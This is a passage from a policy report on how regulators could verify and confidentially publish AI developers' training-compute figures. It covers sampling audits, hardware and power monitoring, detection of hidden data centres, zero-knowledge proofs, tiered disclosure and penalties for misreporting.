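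A secret training run might be a single record in a log of 100,000 jobs, and an auditor who draws 150 records at random would have a 0.15 per cent chance of picking it. The auditor can instead draw records in proportion to their GPU-hours, which makes large jobs much more likely to be picked. If the operator had entered the missing 6 million hours as customer service, the false entry would account for 8.3 per cent of the 72 million hours, and an auditor making 35 weighted draws would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking it. Dividing the run into thousands of small jobs wouldn't help the operator, because together they would still account for 8.3 per cent of the hours.

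An auditor may not recognise every false record they draw. One who recognises only half of them needs about 300 draws instead of 150 in the first example.

The operator also mustn't know in advance which records the auditor will draw. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking that a researcher really carried out a training run, has the researcher first register a digital fingerprint of the records, which would no longer match if anyone altered them. The draw then depends on a random number generated after the registration.

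### Re-running part of a job

To check a training record properly, an auditor has to repeat some of the training. *SciCheck* divides a run into segments, each with a fixed number of adjustments to the model's parameters. For each segment, the researcher saves the model's starting state, a list of the data used and the parameters at the end. The auditor reloads the starting state, repeats the steps and measures how far the resulting parameters are from the recorded ones, relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment.

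If a run has 1,000 segments, repeating a random 30 of them takes 3 per cent of the original compute. If a tenth of the segments were false, this check would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. For a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, repeating 30 segments would take about a million H100-hours, or $2 million at $2 an hour. A regulator could afford this for a few important models a year but not for every job in the log.

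Repeating a segment also helps check the total. The auditor can measure how many operations one adjustment takes and multiply by the number of adjustments in the run. Each segment has to begin with the parameters the previous one ended with, so the operator can't simply leave out a stretch in the middle. But the method doesn't reveal abandoned runs or jobs the operator never logged. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might be able to fabricate records that pass the check, and they want further tests to catch this.

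An auditor who checks training by repeating steps needs a lot of access. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes this kind of check for companies that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model. Before repeating a step, the auditor has to restore the saved model, along with the training software's running averages of past adjustments, its position in the dataset and the state of its random-number generator. An auditor of a leading developer would therefore hold most of what a thief would want. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest repeating the steps in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

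### What Europe could check from documents

The European Commission has no such data centre, but it can demand documents. Erben and colleagues propose that it use them to compare each developer's hardware and parameter estimates. The Commission could add a third estimate based on energy use, since the AI Act already requires developers to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption.

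The energy check compares the reported compute with the electricity used for the run. The invented company in the earlier example trained a model on 4,000 H100s for 51 days, or 4.9 million GPU-hours. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server, that is 4.9 gigawatt-hours. If the electricity records showed twice as much, the Commission would ask whether the company had used twice as many chips or run them for twice as long. The check is not fully independent of the hardware estimate, because both rely on the same assumption about utilisation to calculate FLOP.

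Erben and colleagues treat a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as implausible, since honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. This test is very loose, because a developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP but submitted documents for 9 × 10^24 would be wrong by less than a factor of six. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing documents can't detect fraud if the developer has made its false figures consistent. To be certain, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware.

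Cloud companies' records are a partial substitute. A cloud company knows from its billing that a customer had, for example, 20,000 chips on a fast network for three months, which suggests a large training run and limits how large it could have been. But around three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company for data to support their reports. This would mostly help honest developers, though if nearly all of them took part, the regulator would know to start by questioning the developers that hadn't.

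They also want the Commission to keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners, using company announcements, mandatory reports and chip sales. The map would show which companies could have trained a model above the threshold without notifying anyone.

### Counting the chips

All of these calculations need a reliable count of the chips. Invoices, shipping papers and cloud bills are the easiest evidence to collect. Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable now, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns.

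*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates several ways to check that exported chips are where they should be. A government could also use most of these methods to check a developer's declared chips.

| Check | How it works | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | The auditor follows a random sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers | Relatively established | Low |
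| On-site inspection | Inspectors count chips and compare serial numbers with the records | Established | High |
| Directed video tour | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them to | Relatively established | Medium |
| Return request | The owner has a day or two to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy or similar office | Novel | High |
| Location by response time | The chip answers a signal from a server in a known place | Novel | High |
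| Audit of rented capacity | An auditor checks how much computing a cloud company has provided to its customers | Novel | Medium |

Documents rate lowest because people can forge them. Inspections are harder to cheat, but they aren't foolproof. A 2026 American indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and staged non-working replicas of the missing servers, with serial-number stickers, for an inspection. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check in advance who will meet them, look for tampered labels and make sure the machines work.

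Inspectors also need a list to compare with what they find. American export records show how many chips a company has received over time, which may differ from the number in the building today. The Commerce Department already requires inventories for certain approved data centres abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it require them more widely.

The response-time check relies on the maximum speed of signals. In optical fibre they travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 5 milliseconds of a request is at most 500 kilometres from the server that sent the request. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which is meant to prevent another chip from answering for it. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method is cheap, but it works only once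 a chip is connected, and they acknowledge that a capable adversary could distort the measurements. Nvidia is developing a version of the check.

A chip count gives the auditor the 72 million hours in the earlier example, but the auditor needs other evidence to learn how the operator used them.

### Power and network readings

An auditor can use power readings to check whether chips that the operator calls idle were working. A sensor on each chip reveals much more than a meter for the whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the load behind one meter as the sum of a main training run, smaller runs and fine-tuning jobs. The smaller runs can have a rhythm similar to the main run's, which makes the main run harder to pick out.

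Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that uses a coil to measure the current a chip draws. The monitor learns the pattern of current that the declared work produces and raises an alarm when the current no longer fits, so it doesn't need examples of forbidden work. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference, and the monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

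That result is impressive for one chip, but false alarms multiply with the number of chips. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though this estimate is very uncertain because the rate comes from a single alarm. A real system would have to combine readings or respond only to alarms that persist. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm stayed on for nearly all declared idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But when the recording contained undeclared training, the monitor could miss more of that training without any warning, so someone independent would need to supervise the recording.

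Software that classifies workloads as training, inference or other work is highly accurate in tests. Ansari cites 95 per cent, and Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reached 97 per cent from the power draw of one chip running models that the classifier hadn't seen before. Accuracy is probably lower against an operator who knows the classifier and wants to mislead it. In April 2026 Ansari found no systematic test of that case, but researchers have since begun such tests. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is one example, and it provides the kind of classifier that Seferis and Fist's method for finding split runs needs.

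Even an excellent classifier that mislabelled only 3 per cent of the 72 million hours would get 2.2 million hours wrong, enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A classifier also can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, which is why Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement to other checks.

An auditor can monitor a data centre's network traffic instead of its electricity use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world to store a fingerprint and a time for everything that passes. The operator later has to show, on request, that its declared jobs account for that traffic. Because the device doesn't store the data itself, the auditor doesn't need to read customers' messages.

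This device doesn't monitor communication between chips inside the building, which would reveal more about a training run. Baker and colleagues would place devices there too, but complete coverage would require changing hardware that manufacturers package with the chips. A government could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still be used to answer customers' questions in text, but it couldn't be used efficiently as part of a larger training run.

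### Searching for undeclared sites

In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on the nuclear facilities Iraq had declared. Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to the agency's failure to discover a secret weapons programme. An auditor who checks only declared data centres could make the same mistake.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a computing site must be to escape detection by outsiders. The table combines its findings with the time each site would take to reach the two main legal thresholds if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed.

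| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from above | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 79 years |

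Satellites can help somewhat with California's threshold, because a single site would need about 8,000 chips to reach it within a year, which is not far below the size that satellites can detect. They help much less with the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips could pass that in less than a year while looking like an ordinary commercial building, and cooperating sites could each be smaller still.

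The limit of 10 megawatts is uncertain because it rests on one study. A program trained on satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the study's sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the study didn't involve owners trying to hide their data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

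Electricity records are similarly limited, because a 10-megawatt load stands out to a power company but could belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital rather than a data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore suggests that governments might send inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. It adds that governments could share electricity data more easily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive.

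Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, so there are few places to watch. Tracking new chips doesn't account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that connect 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips with an owner. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million. One owner is unlikely to hold all of those, but the ownership data couldn't rule out a hidden cluster that large.

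### Asking the people who work there

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical reports: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out people who build and maintain the data centres.

Interviews can provide evidence on all the questions an auditor has, including whether the developer has another site. An auditor could ask engineers separately what ran in a certain week and compare their answers with the log. Staff are unlikely to know the exact FLOP total, so interviews are better at exposing a hidden project than at correcting a reported total. They work less well if only a few trusted people know about the project, and fewer people will need to know as AI systems take over more of the research.

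Employees can also come forward without waiting for an interview. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, though Erben and colleagues leave open whether those protections are enough for compute reporting.

### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance without the others, so that the whole system doesn't fail if one layer does. They also list 15 supplementary methods, including financial audits, satellite images and workload classification, that they consider too limited or too easy to circumvent to form a layer.

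| Layer | What the checker relies on | Main obstacle | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records that the chip makes of its own work | Existing features are probably hackable, and replacing millions of chips is expensive | Needs years of work |
| Network taps | Copies of data that move between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research and manufacturing |
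| Physical sensors | Power readings, with re-running of sampled jobs | Imprecise, and needs a trusted data centre | Needs research; early tests on single chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations deliberately | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Ready |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Some people lie well | Ready |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacking | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings | Already in use for other purposes |

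Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that governments could begin physical inspections immediately, while most other methods need years of research. They think better access can often replace missing technology, so a government that lets inspectors into its data centres has less need for a perfect sensor. One of their more hopeful estimates is that engineers would need less than two years to design and test a secure processor that attaches to existing chips.

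Ansari's review of hardware methods is the most recent of the three and rates them separately for different uses. Billing records, rough power monitoring and workload classification with a cooperative operator are available now. A tamper-resistant meter that counts operations inside the chip would be the most direct way to check totals, but Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If companies started in 2027, they would finish between 2032 and 2035. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but its designers intended them for finding faults and didn't protect them against a dishonest owner.

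None of the regimes that Ansari reviewed uses these methods to check developers' figures. This is partly a choice. Much of the difficulty in the table arises because Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, want methods that would work against a government that cheats with the help of its chip designers, cloud companies and developers. The regimes don't have to assume this, because a regulator checking a company in its own country can usually trust some of those parties. If it trusts the cloud company's bills and the chip maker's sales records, it can check a developer's hours against them without fitting a sensor to every chip.

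Such a regulator would still need people to do the work. Avellar and Grunewald say the American export-control bureau is short of money and hampered by outdated technology, and they don't expect even the $450 million requested for 2027 to be enough. They propose that private auditors take over much of the checking, but the bureau has no system for accrediting them.

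## How can figures be checked and published without giving secrets away?

The more an auditor can see, the more a developer could lose in a leak. An auditor needs the model itself to repeat part of a training run, and a job-by-job log shows what the company is working on. One remedy is tiered disclosure, which gives the public, auditors and governments different levels of detail. Another is a technical check that confirms a claim without showing the checker the data behind it. Governments could introduce tiers now, but most of the technical checks exist only as designs.

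### What each reader needs

Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, criticises the EU AI Act for not separating publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator. Publication can help competitors copy a product, whereas officials with a legal duty of secrecy can read the same material at less risk. The distinction might apply to compute as follows, with auditors as a further tier.

| Reader | What it wants to know | Detail it needs | Main risk |
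|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether development is speeding up, and whether companies keep their promises | Totals in broad ranges, allocation shares with a margin of error, the auditor's verdict | Rivals and foreign states read the same page |
| An auditor | Whether the figures are true and complete | Job logs, chip inventories, contracts, power records, samples of code and saved models | A leak exposes research methods, and perhaps the model |
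| A government | Which developers need attention, and whether anyone has passed a limit | Exact totals for each model and owner, locations, the audit report | One agency holds the figures of every company |

The EU already uses tiers for technical documentation. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, marks each item as meant for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities or the companies that build products on the model. Developers give those companies their items without being asked, but give the AI Office and national authorities theirs only when the AI Office requests them and states a legal basis and a purpose.

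This arrangement avoids putting every developer's secrets in one file. But the AI Office can't notice something odd in a figure it hasn't requested, such as a training total just below a threshold. Quarterly filing, as ARI proposes for the United States, would let a regulator notice such figures but would put the secrets in one place.

Under any arrangement, an auditor should confirm that the published figure is a correct rounding of the exact figure in the government's file. Otherwise a company could give the public and the government inconsistent figures.

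### Ranges, rounding and delay

How much a published range reveals depends on what outsiders already know. If analysts estimate a model's compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, correct to within a factor of 3, the true total lies between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. If the developer then publishes only a range of 10^25 to 10^26, a rival can rule out totals above 10^26, and the top of the remaining range is six times the bottom instead of nine. A published range of 4 to 6 × 10^25 would reduce that ratio to 1.5 and be nearly as useful to the rival as the exact number.

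The position of the boundaries also matters. If a company rounded its capabilities share to the nearest 5 percentage points, it would report anything from 12.5 to 17.5 per cent as 15 per cent, and readers couldn't tell whether it was obeying the 15 per cent cap that Dean and Larsen suggest. Bands of 10 to 15 and 15 to 20 per cent are just as wide, but they would show whether the share was above the cap.

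Ranges protect less when a company reports often. If it moves from the 1 to 2 million chip range to the 2 to 4 million range between two monthly reports, everyone knows that it had about 2 million chips at that time. Less frequent reports or wider ranges would make such crossings rarer.

Delaying publication mainly protects a company's plans. If the regulator received allocation figures at once and the public received them six months later, a competitor would usually learn of a large training run too late to prepare for the launch. Delay does less to hide how efficiently a company trains its models, because a rival a year behind can still learn from the total compute used to train a model released six months ago. Delay also makes the public figures outdated. If a company's compute quadruples every year, figures published six months late would show only half of what it now has. Where compute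 is capped, the auditor could immediately publish whether the company complied and release the figures later.

### What an industry total gives away

Even an industry-wide total can reveal a firm's compute use if the industry has only a few firms. Suppose firms A, B and C use 40, 50 and 10 units of compute, and a regulator publishes only the total of 100. Firm A subtracts its own 40 and learns that the other two use 60 between them. If A also knows, perhaps from a supplier, that C uses between 8 and 12, then B must use between 48 and 52. A therefore knows B's figure to within 4 per cent.

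Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish sales or output for an industry with few firms. They test each total and withhold any that would reveal too much. The limits in this table are illustrative, and agencies often keep their actual limits secret.

| Rule | When the agency withholds the total | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | Fewer than a set number of firms contribute, often three | Publish if the minimum is three |
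| Dominance | The largest firms exceed a set share, such as 85 per cent for the top two | Withhold, because A and B have 90 per cent |
| p-per-cent | The second-largest firm could estimate the largest to within p per cent by subtraction | Publish if p is 10, withhold if p is 25 |
| pq | The same, but assuming that firms already know each other's figures to within q per cent | Withhold if p is 10 and q is 20 |

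The minimum is usually at least three because, with two firms, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. Even with three, two firms that share their numbers can work out the third's. The p-per-cent rule looks at the remainder after removing the two largest firms, which is C's 10 units here. That remainder is all that obscures B's figure from A, so the agency withholds the total if

remainder < (p ÷ 100) × largest firm's figure

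With p at 10, the right-hand side is 5 and the total passes. The pq rule multiplies the remainder by q ÷ 100, since A's uncertainty about C protects B. If A knows C's figure to within 20 per cent, the left-hand side drops to 2 and the total fails. The pq rule suits AI best, because developers know a good deal about each other.

A total for the five leading developers would probably be safe to publish for now. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025 add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents, and the top two developers have 54 per cent of that. From an exact total, Google DeepMind could subtract its own 1.58 million and Epoch AI's ranges for Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. That would put OpenAI between about 0.5 and 2.6 million, a wider range than the one Epoch AI already publishes.

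A combined total protects each company's figure less as other figures come out. If OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI each published an exact number, perhaps for investors, DeepMind could subtract those three and its own from the total to get Meta's exactly. If a company joins or leaves the group, the change in the total is roughly that company's figure. Statistical agencies therefore often withhold extra numbers that would pass the tests by themselves, to stop readers from calculating the ones that failed. A regulator would also have to test the total for each purpose separately, since one company might do most of the industry's safety research.

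Census offices sometimes add random noise to their results. This works well with thousands of respondents, but with five developers, noise large enough to conceal OpenAI's contribution could be more than a quarter of the total.

Companies can also calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone. Each company splits its number into random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Every company then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result, and these results add up to the industry total. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to measure pay gaps without revealing their payrolls. This method removes the need for the central file, but A can still subtract 40 from 100, and the calculation doesn't detect false numbers.

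### Legal protection and its limits

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential. *Recital 167* in the Act's preamble, available on the European Commission's website, lists trade secrets, business information, and public and national security among the interests this protects. A developer's chip count could be protected on several of these grounds.

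Gauci thinks the article protects companies too well. Authorities may demand only what is "strictly necessary", a phrase the Act doesn't define, while a company can claim secrecy with little evidence and delay an investigation. He contrasts this with a February 2025 ruling on the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't refuse access merely by citing trade secrets, and that an authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. The ruling concerned data protection law, and Gauci extends it to AI developers. He also wants companies to justify a secrecy claim within 30 days or show the material to the authority in a secure setting.

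Gauci wrote a year before the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists powers to demand technical documents, test models and impose fines. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can also fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. These powers give officials more leverage than Gauci's account suggests, though a developer could still contest what is strictly necessary.

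California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than silent omission because readers know something is missing and an investigator can ask for it later. The law also exempts incident reports from California's public records act.

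At the federal level, the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019. It ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that information qualifies if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, without proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer would have trouble claiming the exemption for a figure it had already announced to impress investors.

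### The regulator as a target

Compute filings could be stolen even if confidentiality law barred officials from sharing them. In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and copied company results before they were published. The regulator later alleged in its charges that traders made at least $4.1 million from the stolen results. Compute filings would attract foreign intelligence services as well as traders.

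European officials have said little about how they would manage a related risk, the misuse of access to AI models. When OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a cybersecurity model in 2026, reporters asked how the Commission would keep unauthorized people from getting it. A spokesman named three bodies that might receive access and promised the necessary precautions without specifying them, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Access to a model is more dangerous than a table of chip-hours, but each additional office that holds compute figures also gives attackers another place to steal them from.

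A regulator can reduce the damage from a data theft by holding less data. For instance, it could store only a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each company's job log. The company keeps the log, and if officials later ask to see it, they recompute the hash to check that nothing has changed. The company has to add a long random number to the data before hashing it. Otherwise, if the data were just the percentage of compute spent on safety, rounded to a whole number, a thief who stole the hash could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which matched.

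Officials who hold only hashes can't analyse the underlying data. They couldn't, for example, add up one developer's jobs at three cloud companies or notice that a total had jumped. A sensible compromise would be for officials to hold exact totals in a well-protected file but only hashes of the logs, which would stay with the companies.

### Proving a claim with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a friend proves to a colour-blind person that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. If the balls looked identical to the friend, 20 correct answers in a row would happen only about once in a million attempts. The colour-blind person becomes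 convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is red.

Proofs about a few numbers are already practical, and some cryptocurrencies use them to check payments while hiding the amounts. A developer could likewise publish its compute figures in encrypted form and prove that they add up to less than 10^26. But the proof would cover only the numbers the developer entered. To show that those numbers describe a real training run, the proof has to cover the training itself.

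Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), propose a way to do this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its data and its starting parameters.
2. During training, the developer's software publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. A device on the network cables, which the auditor controls, hashes the traffic between servers.
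3. Once the developer can no longer change these hashes, the auditor picks some steps at random.
4. The developer repeats those steps and feeds the results into a program. It produces a proof that they match the hashes and that the arithmetic is right.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model or the data.

The auditor's network device is there because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

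Existing proof systems are far too slow for frontier training runs. The fastest takes under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed one input correctly. Another takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a model of that size. A frontier run has millions of steps and trains a much larger model. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

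Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the burden on the developer at only 2 to 10 per cent, because the chips train normally and the auditor checks a sample. That is $2 million to $10 million for a model with 405 billion parameters and a $100 million budget. Most of it comes from making the chips give exactly the same result each time they repeat a calculation. That part was measured on a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips, so the figure for a frontier run is an extrapolation.

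They expect a working proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, and list thirteen unsolved problems. The first version would cover only the pre-training of dense models. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs across several data centres, which make up much of what leading developers do today. It also would not show that the company had no other runs.

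### Receipts from chips and sealed facilities

Another approach builds the check into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small extra processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. It records the work and signs the record with a secret key. The processors on different chips then combine their records into one signed receipt, which might show that the developer trained a model with less than a stated number of FLOP, without giving the exact total. If somebody tries to open the case, the device erases its key and can't sign anything more.

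This too is still only a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. The closest existing product is confidential computing, which encrypts data on a chip and lets the chip prove some facts about itself. In April 2025, the versions for AI chips didn't yet support jobs that use several chips at once, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom chips good enough for this purpose are six to ten years away, and object that only a few companies could make them.

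Developers may worry more about losing control of their chips than about secrecy. The same processor could block forbidden work, and one option would have it disable the chip if the owner missed a regular software update. A company that accepted the device to protect its secrets would also be accepting controls that a government might one day use to restrict its computing.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a sealed facility for use between rival states. Network devices hash a data centre's traffic, much like the fingerprinting device described earlier, and the inspecting side keeps only the signed hashes. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching records into the facility, which has no outside connection. Computers there confirm that the records match the hashes, evaluate them and release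 only an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand. Separate machines each do the critical calculations and compare results, so neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

Cankaya describes the proposal as a working draft, asks specialists to find its mistakes, and calls its account of possible attacks under-developed. The proposal also sets ambitious goals, which are to use standard components, be installed within weeks or months, and cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors. A harder problem is that a failed match could result from cheating or a random hardware error. If inspectors treat every error as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if operators can blame failed matches on faults, cheating becomes safer. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate failed matches.

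Cankaya also argues that a training total, or the split between training and inference, is too coarse to expose secret AI development, and so wants evidence that can identify every workload. That may be right for a treaty between hostile states. A domestic regulator checking a company's compute allocation can use a simpler method, in which auditors read the logs on the company's premises and leave with only their conclusions. METR's review at Anthropic came close to this and needed no new hardware.

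### How vague wording emptied the training-data summaries

Protecting secrets can also weaken disclosure laws, because a company can use exemptions and vague standards to comply while revealing very little. The best evidence of this so far comes from laws on training data, which developers guard as closely as compute figures.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and update the summary at least every six months if they keep training on new data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The template gives the size of the data only in broad bands, which limits how much anyone can learn from it. Maynard, a blogger who compiled the summaries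 into a dataset, could rank the sizes only from 1 to 3.

At first the leading developers published almost nothing. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found brief descriptions from OpenAI, Google and Mistral that fell far short of the template. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported finding no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They reviewed five summaries from other developers, mostly open-source teams, using the grading method in their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

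That finding is now out of date. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and five days later AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and named 46 models that seemed to lack one. Some large developers had filed before August, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines helped. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* treats them as the end of a cooperative period. According to Mondaq, more than 30 of the recipients had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks.

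The content improved much less than the count. AIAL, where the same researchers publish their results, grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
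| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Every OpenAI and Anthropic summary graded by December got a D+ for usefulness. In August, AIAL noted that no developer had named the websites it collected text from, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Some wrote that they "may" filter out illegal material, so readers couldn't tell whether they had. The researchers who made these judgements want more disclosure, and their grades carry no legal weight, but anyone can check whether a summary names a website.

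California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and had a similar result. It requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 categories, including the data's sources and size, which developers may give as a range. Mondaq notes that the law doesn't define how much detail is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic published documents that addressed the categories without identifying a single dataset. OpenAI disclosed that some of its data "may be protected by copyright". xAI sued the state instead, arguing that the law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets.

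Blankvoort and colleagues infer from the open-source summaries that well-funded companies could write good ones too. The summaries do show that a small team can manage the work, but open-source teams have fewer secrets to protect, so a leading developer could still lose something by publishing as much detail. Large developers also have to consider copyright lawsuits, so trade secrecy may explain only part of their vagueness. A compute total carries less of that legal risk and is harder to make vague than a description.

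A compute disclosure could be just as uninformative if each company chose its own ranges, counting rules and grounds for redaction. A stricter law would fix the unit and the width of the ranges. It would also require a developer that withheld a figure to say publicly which figure it was, justify the omission and show the regulator the exact number.

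## What makes honest reporting the better choice for an operator?

An operator that could falsify its compute figures may still report honestly, because its staff would object or because it values its reputation. A regulator can't rely on either, so it has to ensure that operators can expect to lose more by lying than they gain.

### When a false report pays

The basic calculation compares the gain from a false report, G, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the probability p that the regulator finds out. Misreporting doesn't pay if

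p × F > G

Suppose a company would gain $200 million from a false report and has a 20 per cent chance of detection. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. A gain of that size is plausible, since it is roughly one day's revenue for a company as large as Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to about $185 million a day. Evading a cap on research could easily be worth more. Staying below a reporting threshold is usually worth less, because it mainly saves paperwork and testing.

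The necessary penalty is smaller if the regulator can also take away the gain. A penalty of $800 million is then enough, because the company risks losing $1 billion in total. The necessary penalty is also smaller if the company has to repeat the lie. With four quarterly reports a year and an independent 20 per cent chance of detection each time, the chance of detection over the year is 59 per cent, so a penalty of about $340 million would cancel a $200 million gain.

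Fines stop deterring violations when the gain is very large. A company that believes it is close to automating its own research might value a few months' lead at $20 billion. If the chance of detection were 20 per cent, no fine below $100 billion would deter it. The regulator would then have to detect the violation early enough to stop it.

### What the laws threaten

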